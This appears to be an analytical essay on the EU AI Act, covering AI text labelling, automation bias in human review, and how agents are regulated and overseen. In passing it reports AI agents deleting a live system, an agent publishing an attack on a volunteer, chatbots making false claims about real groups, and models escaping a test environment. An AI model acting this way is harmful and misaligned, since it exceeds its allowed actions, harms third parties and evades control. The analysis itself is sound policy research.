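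Models that scored between 88 and 96 per cent on sound questions scored only between 19 and 70 per cent when the questions contained a subtle false premise. A reporter may introduce such a premise by misremembering a detail and asking for an article that includes it. But over 70 per cent of all errors came from failing to find the right source, and a model that found it almost always extracted the right answer. An AI summary of a document supplied by the editor should therefore contain fewer errors than an article for which the AI has to find the facts itself.

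Two other tests in 2026 also had mixed results. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. According to its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current or applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it. In a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

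All these tests examined answers to individual users, which the labelling rule does not cover unless somebody publishes them. The results give only a rough idea of what an editor would find in AI drafts.

### How well people catch the errors

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, leads people to follow bad advice and to miss problems the machine has not flagged.

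*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
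|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The sample was small and the AI was simulated, so the figures may not apply to everyday practice.

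Other medical studies have similar findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation in which wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their baseline. It adds that people defer more when a suggestion is harder to verify, and that AI explanations do not reliably help. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians were similarly biased towards a language model's advice, even when it was wrong.

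These percentages can't be assumed to hold for editors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. A radiologist has to judge an image, whereas an editor can often call the mayor or check the minutes. The finding about verification, probably the most relevant to newsrooms, suggests that review works best when the sources are at hand and worst when the AI has supplied facts from unknown sources.

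There is little direct evidence about journalists. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) followed two professionals who used AI to turn articles into short news videos. Their work contained six major and eight minor errors, and the AI had introduced nine of the 14. Most of the examples were faults of style or length, such as empty dialogue, but one script had a character "training" railings. The journalist explained, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." Two people are too few to support a general conclusion, but the explanation describes automation bias well.

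*The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) examined four Norwegian newsrooms around the 2025 parliamentary election. All four required a person to approve AI content before publication and wanted any exceptions clearly marked, which is close to what Article 50(4) requires. But managers at Dagbladet and VG said their organisations had to become more tolerant of errors caused by AI, while a manager at TV2 would not accept two or three errors in every AI-assisted story. The excerpts quote managers' opinions and do not show how many errors the newsrooms published.

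### Overseers and discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination, a risk that Article 14 on human oversight is partly meant to reduce. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a biased one.

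Gaudeul and colleagues reported at a conference that the professionals in their study followed the AI's advice in 55 per cent of cases and were no more likely to reject it when the AI was biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in a summary of the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Using the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not remove it, because the participants had biases of their own. In interviews, they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

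The experiment is more relevant to the CV-screening tool than to the news site. A recruiter who sees one low score cannot tell whether the tool marks down foreign names, because the bias only shows up across many applicants. A reviewer can find an invented quotation in a single article, so reviewing individual outputs is better for catching factual errors than discrimination, which calls for tests of the whole system.

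### Green's objection and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the American scholar Ben Green argued that requiring human oversight can do harm. He cited evidence that people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. In his view, a rule that assumes they can makes a flawed system look safe, so authorities adopt it more readily. When the system then causes harm, its vendor and the officials who chose it face less accountability, and the blame can fall on the person assigned to oversee it. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

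The objection applies well to the CV tool. If the tool unfairly rejects good applicants, the vendor can point out that a recruiter could have overruled it. But that recruiter may have lacked the data to notice the pattern and had little encouragement to disagree.

Green's argument fits published text less well. Green was writing about decisions that an agency could have left to people, whereas a publisher that gives up on review may publish the draft unread. Even a mediocre check will catch some errors. The exception in Article 50(4) also requires someone to hold editorial responsibility, usually the publisher, so a junior editor is less likely to take all the blame. The exception still creates some false security, because it removes the label after a check that may have missed errors.

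Defenders of oversight reply that it works under the right conditions. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives examples of people who intervened successfully, including operators of autonomous cars and child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's advice. To address the failures, it proposes testing whether oversight works in a particular use. This is quite close to Green's proposal, but more hopeful about the overseers.

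Better training, another common suggestion, may not be enough. The same article reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Teaching people to check claims against their sources might help more than teaching them how language models work.

Giving reviewers more time helps only if they use it to check something. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes earlier findings on time pressure as inconsistent and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

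Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override a high-risk system, but a recruiter may still hesitate to override a hiring tool if they must justify every override in writing but can follow the tool without explanation. Interviews in the Joint Research Centre's study pointed to a need for guidance on when to override. Editors similarly need permission to hold back an article even if the site then misses its daily target.

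### What labels do to readers

An AI label can make people trust a text less, even if the text is true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made a nationally representative sample of UK adults rate content as less accurate but had limited effects on the other outcomes. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes earlier research in which labels reduced trust even in true headlines, because participants assumed that AI had written the whole text.

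The publisher may also lose trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust in the people who disclosed it. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), this happened whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. A publisher that labels its AI-generated articles may therefore be trusted less than one that hides its use of AI, at least until the hidden use is discovered.

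Labels do much less to protect readers from persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which messages about public policy shifted participants' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to an AI, some saw one attributing it to a human, and some saw no label. Although 94.6 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they found the message or whether they would share it.

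The result on accuracy conflicts with the British study, and the wider evidence is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which arguments labelled as AI-written were significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. In another, the label made little difference when the message suited the reader's personality.

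The wording of the labels may explain some of the differences in results. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on a chatbot that flatters its users. A label saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect on how users saw it. Labels that warned of the flattery reduced trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did little to reduce the chatbot's influence. *Unspectacular Feed* similarly reports that warnings about misleading content discourage sharing more than labels that only disclose AI origin.

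The EU's icon is a plain label and does not indicate that nobody checked the text. A label reading "No editor has checked this article" would be more informative and might make readers more careful, though publishers would surely dislike it.

### Trust in text without a label

Putting warnings on only some items can also make the others seem more credible, which researchers call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this effect persists even when the labelling policy is explained to participants. The research concerned credibility warnings on disputed content, so it is only indirect evidence about AI labels. But if the effect also applies to AI labels, a site that unlawfully omits them would avoid the loss of trust they cause and gain credibility from other publishers' labels.

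In a related experiment, participants read Airbnb profiles that were all written by humans. They put less trust in the profiles presented as AI-written, but only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Readers of the web in 2026 are in a similar position, because they also expect a mixture of human and AI text.

The law requires no label on either a human-written article or a reviewed AI one, but many readers see the two differently. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which 62 per cent of people were comfortable with news made entirely by humans, 21 per cent with news made by AI under human oversight, and 12 per cent with news made by AI alone. Oversight therefore closed only a small part of the gap between AI and human news. In *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026), 24 of 34 participants wanted governments to regulate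 AI disclosure in news, and the paper reports that readers rejected the idea that human oversight makes disclosure unnecessary. The sample was very small, and people who ask for labels may still react badly to them.

Researchers have tested labels that mention human review, but not in a way that isolates the effect of mentioning it. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), an eye-tracking study of people reading news, uses short labels that only briefly describe the AI's role and detailed labels that state that a human reviewed the article. The detailed labels also describe the AI's tasks, express a commitment to transparency and give an address for reporting errors. If readers respond differently to the two kinds of label, the mention of review may not be the reason.

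### What this means for a rule that depends on review

The evidence suggests that review reduces errors but does not guarantee accuracy. If editors had reviewed the 100 AI articles in the American audit and fully corrected half of the 41 that contained false claims, about 20 would still have been wrong, four times as many as among the human articles. Under the EU rule, none of the 100 would have needed a label. The figure of half is an assumption, because none of these studies measured how many factual errors editors catch in AI drafts.

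The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give the same AI drafts to three groups of editors. One group would approve them quickly, one would read them closely, and one would check every claim against its source. The researchers would then count the remaining errors and the hours spent. The results would show whether the Commission was right to insist on fact-checking and roughly what fact-checking costs a small publisher.

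These studies also do not show how publishers respond to the duty, which began only in August 2026. The loss of trust gives publishers a reason to review their articles, but also a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Repeating the American audit in Europe would show how much AI text is labelled, but researchers would need access to newsrooms or their records to find out how much of the unlabelled AI text had been through a real review.

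It is also unclear how readers interpret a missing label, and many have probably never heard of the rule. A survey experiment could compare the EU icon with a notice that nobody has checked the text, and measure how much readers trust unlabelled articles shown beside each one.

In the meantime, publishers could test their own review. An editor-in-chief could add known errors to a sample of AI drafts, count how many the staff catch, and remove the rest before publication. If the staff miss most of them, the publisher would have good reason to keep labeling its articles, even if the law didn't require it.

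## Chatbots and agents: output that takes effect with no prior check

The labelling rule for text in Article 50(4) applies only to what is published, and most AI output never is. It answers one person's question, or it is an action, such as running code, sending an email or paying for a hotel room. No general rule in the AI Act requires a person to approve such output first. Chatbots and agents must disclose that they are AI. Article 14 requires human oversight only for high-risk uses, and only the makers of models with systemic risk have to look for large-scale dangers. Much of the protection for the people affected comes from other laws, and most of it applies after the harm is done.

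### What chatbots and agents must disclose

Article 50(1) requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) make this duty, too, depend partly on human review. For example, if an insurer uses a language model to answer customers' emails and the model sends the answers itself, they must disclose that an AI wrote them. The insurer needs no notice if employees properly review the answers and send them as their own, but merely giving employees a chance to step in is not enough.

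An insurer's chatbot that discloses that it is an AI and then misstates the cancellation terms still complies with Article 50(1). The Act also bans AI that harmfully manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, but that ban does not cover ordinary errors.

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover them, though it calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". Under the guidelines on Article 50, an agent that makes a booking or negotiates a contract should disclose both that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Article 50 itself requires only that the agent disclose it is an AI. The further disclosure is non-binding advice, but it helps a hotel owner who receives a strange request know whom to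 contact. If a provider can't tell in advance whether its agent will deal with people, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

Some damaging actions by AI agents involve no conversation. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. The Act's oversight rules would probably not cover such an agent even after they begin to apply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre as high-risk because it protects people and equipment from physical damage. The guidelines exclude tools that only improve the service, even though a fault in one might take the service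 offline.

### An agent that rejects job applicants

Suppose an employer buys a recruitment agent from a vendor that built it on another company's model. Overnight, the agent reads 4,000 applications, ranks the applicants, and writes and sends 3,900 rejections.

The agent is high-risk because recruitment is in Annex III. Under the draft guidelines, it would be high-risk even if a recruiter approved every rejection, since human involvement cannot change what a system is for. Dragoş Tudorache's 2022 amendment, by contrast, would have exempted text generators whose output people always reviewed. The Commission counts human involvement only as evidence that a system does something minor, such as preparing files for a person to assess.

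The vendor might try to divide the agent into parts, because the draft exempts a tool that only schedules interviews or acknowledges applications. But the draft treats linked agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so the part that writes the rejections would be high-risk along with the part that ranks the applicants. The exemption also doesn't cover any system that profiles people, which an agent does when it judges applicants' suitability from their personal data.

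From 2 December 2027, the vendor will have to design the agent so that people can oversee and stop it. The employer will have to assign competent people to do so, follow the vendor's instructions and suspend the agent if it endangers applicants' rights. The employer will also have to tell applicants that it uses the agent, and applicants will be able to ask how the agent affected the decision. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that most private employers will not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the agent, though public bodies will. None of these duties requires anyone to read a rejection before the agent sends it.

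The model's provider has the same duties whatever the agent does. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must consider what the model can do with tools and little supervision, but does not have to check how this employer treats applicants.

Now suppose the employer buys a different agent, built on the same model, that books business trips.

| Requirement | Recruitment agent | Travel agent |
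|---|---|---|
| Disclose that it is an AI | Yes, if it corresponds with applicants | Yes, if it corresponds with hotel staff, for example |
| Design for human oversight | Yes, from December 2027 | No |
| Assign people to oversee it | Yes, from December 2027 | No |
| Tell the people affected and explain decisions | Yes, from December 2027 | No |
| Documentation, and systemic-risk duties where they apply | Yes, for the model's provider | Yes, for the model's provider |
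| Have a person approve each output | No | No |

Almost none of the duties that concern the finished product apply to the travel agent. This is reasonable if the worst likely outcome is a non-refundable flight to the wrong city. But an agent with access to the company's whole bank account would be classified the same way, because classification under the Act depends on the system's purpose and not on how much it can spend.

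Many companies sell one general agent for both tasks. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, it is unsettled whether such a provider could avoid the high-risk class just by describing its product carefully, and the draft guidelines helpfully clarify this. Under the draft, the European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Banning those uses in the terms of service would not help if the advertising promoted them.

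The draft would bring back much of the Council's 2022 approach, which lawmakers had dropped from the Act. A provider would have to either exclude recruitment and every other high-risk use in all its materials or accept the high-risk duties for the whole agent, even when the agent only books flights. The draft is not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

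### Whether the Act fits agents

In June 2025 The Future Society published *Ahead of the Curve*, a report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet on agents under the Act. In a talk on the report, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet described an agent as a general-purpose model with "scaffolding", the software around the model that lets it use tools and act. The rules for models therefore apply to the model, and the rules for systems apply to the agent. The report divides safety measures among the model's provider, the agent's provider and the deployer. It gives particular responsibility to the model's provider because that provider has the most expertise and resources.

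On this view, the Act mainly needs a sensible division of labour. Only the provider of the recruitment agent's model can train it to resist manipulation, while the vendor decides which tools the agent may use and the employer knows what the job requires.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) also work within the existing rules in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. One of them, Aleksandr Tiulkanov, argued in 2023 that ChatGPT fell outside Parliament's proposed entry for text generators. They advise an agent's provider to start by listing everything the agent can do, the data and systems it uses and the people it affects, since these facts determine which laws apply. But they conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways nobody can trace. If they are right, a vendor could not lawfully sell such an agent once the high-risk duties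 begin.

A policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, called existing EU rules insufficient for agents and wanted continuous oversight (ACM, *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe*, 2025). Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the Act covers agents in principle but fails in practice.

The two sides are closer than they appear. They disagree more about whether anyone can carry out the duties than about whether the duties apply. Oueslati co-wrote both the 2025 report and the 2026 article, and Nannini and colleagues quote the report's prediction that the Act's technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

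Oversight is the clearest problem. Under Article 14, a person should be able to understand what a high-risk system is doing and stop it safely. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that an automatic shutdown works only if someone has predicted what should trigger it, and that undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to. An employer can't unsend a rejection the way it can restore a deleted file from a backup. People may also be too slow to follow an agent that takes hundreds of steps a minute.

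Researchers also disagree about how much the deployer has to do. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, a vendor must specify oversight measures, but the Act does not clearly oblige the employer to implement complex ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reads the rules more strictly and suggests that planning an agent's oversight could be part of the deployer's duty under Article 26. The stricter reading seems better where the vendor's instructions are specific, because the employer has to follow them. If the instructions only say "supervise the agent appropriately", the employer could do very little and still claim to have complied.

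Chains of agents are harder still. The recruitment agent might query another company's agent to check an applicant's employment history, and that agent might query a third. Under the draft guidelines, the chain can count as one system if somebody configured it for recruitment. The guidelines are less helpful if the agents connect to each other while running, because no single company then designed the whole chain.

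Nugteren notes in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that the safety measures in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models include techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents. But Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Code does not explain what a model's provider should do about harm that arises only when agents interact, or whether the provider is responsible for it.

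There are calls for technical standards that address agents explicitly, and for guidance from the AI Office for model providers. The Commission is preparing guidelines on how companies in a supply chain share responsibility, and has sought outside help with testing agents' safety. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed agents as a possible subject for its future advice.

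This work would help most with high-risk agents and the most capable models. *Regulating AI Agents* focuses on agents that are both high-risk and built on a model with systemic risk. An AI travel agent built on a smaller model is in neither group, so better standards for Article 14 would not change what its provider has to do.

### Which actions a person should approve

A company can keep people in control of an agent by having them approve every action, approve only the consequential ones, or monitor the agent and stop it if necessary. Article 14 does not specify which of these methods to use, and the best choice depends on the task.

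Suppose the recruitment agent takes five actions for each of the 4,000 applicants, from opening the application to sending the reply. If a recruiter spends ten seconds approving each action, the 20,000 approvals take about 56 hours, and ten seconds is too short to read a CV. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this kind of blanket approval formally complies with Article 14 but undermines its purpose. Studies of automation bias suggest that people who approve thousands of harmless steps are likely to approve a harmful one too.

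If the recruiter approves only the 3,900 rejections and spends two minutes on each, the work takes 130 hours. That is more than twice as long, but the recruiter can at least compare each application with the job's requirements. For travel, the same method takes little of the user's time, because the agent can compare 300 flights by itself and ask once before it pays.

Selective approval depends on correctly identifying which actions are consequential. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* similarly argues that human oversight is meaningful only if the software that decides when to ask a person is well calibrated. Leaving that decision to the agent would be risky, because the agent may misjudge an action for the same reason that it chose it. Nannini and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's permissions outside the model. For example, a company's payment system could refuse any purchase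 above €500 that a manager has not approved, whatever reasons the agent gives.

Monitoring takes the least staff time but allows some harm before anyone intervenes. If the recruitment agent sends its 3,900 rejections in an hour and the supervisor notices a fault after 20 minutes, about 1,300 people have already received one. The employer could make the stop button much more useful by holding the letters for a day, so that someone can examine a sample and check the whole group for signs of discrimination.

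When an agent can do serious or irreversible damage, the best default seems to be requiring approval for consequential actions and setting fixed limits. Monitoring is enough if the company can easily reverse the agent's actions. Approving every action makes sense mainly during a short trial, when the company doesn't yet know which actions are dangerous. Even fixed limits can fail, as they did when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

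### Data protection and automated decisions

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer than the AI Act to requiring human review of the recruitment agent's decisions, and it already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 among the rules that apply to a recruitment agent.

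A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "approve" without considering the case. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, ranking job applicants could count as an automated decision if recruiters almost always follow the ranking.

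Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary to enter into a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. European data protection authorities have accepted that a company with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically. An employer with 4,000 would have a weaker case. Even when the contract or consent exception applies, the applicant can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. The employer has to provide human review only after the rejection, and only for applicants who ask. Many won't ask, especially if they don't know that a machine rejected them.

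Article 22 would seldom apply to the travel agent, because a choice of hotel rarely affects anyone that seriously.

### Liability for damage

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the defect is in the model, the model's maker can be liable alongside the company that built the agent.

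The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. An agent that deletes a family's photographs could therefore lead to a claim. The buyer of a flight to the wrong city has suffered only a financial loss, and a rejected applicant has suffered discrimination at most, so both would have to rely on contract law, national liability rules or discrimination law instead. The directive also does not compensate companies, so most businesses whose systems a coding agent damages cannot claim under it.

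A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have covered more kinds of harm and made it easier to sue someone whose fault had led to harm by an AI system. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. A rejected job applicant might have used that presumption against an employer that had ignored the vendor's instructions on oversight. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such applicants now depend on national rules of evidence, which vary by country.

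### Courts and false statements by chatbots

German courts have begun to hold companies responsible for false statements that their AI systems make about others. On 23 September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had claimed on X that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact (heise online's *LG Hamburg*). The court found that it had jurisdiction over xAI, an American company, because Grok had posted in German, for German users, about a German association (Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*).

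A Munich case concerned output that was closer to a private answer than Grok's public post was. A search engine had responded to a search with an AI overview that linked a company to fraud and claimed that the company lured customers into unwanted subscriptions. On 28 May 2026, the court (LG München I, 2026) prohibited the defendant from making or spreading these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. According to the text in Bavaria's online legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2026), the court rejected part of the application.

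Both decisions are interim orders from regional courts, so they do not settle the law for Europe, but they suggest that an operator cannot defend itself by saying that no employee wrote or read the statement. This gives operators a reason to filter claims about real people and correct them quickly, but it will not lead them to have a person check every answer.

An injunction also requires someone to discover the false claim. Campact could see what Grok had posted on X, but if a chatbot accuses someone of fraud in private conversations, that person may never find out. With agents, the victim may know about the statement but not whom to sue. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an agent that, in February 2026, published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Such a victim first has to find out who was running the agent. This would be easier if agents named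 the person they act for, as the Commission recommends.
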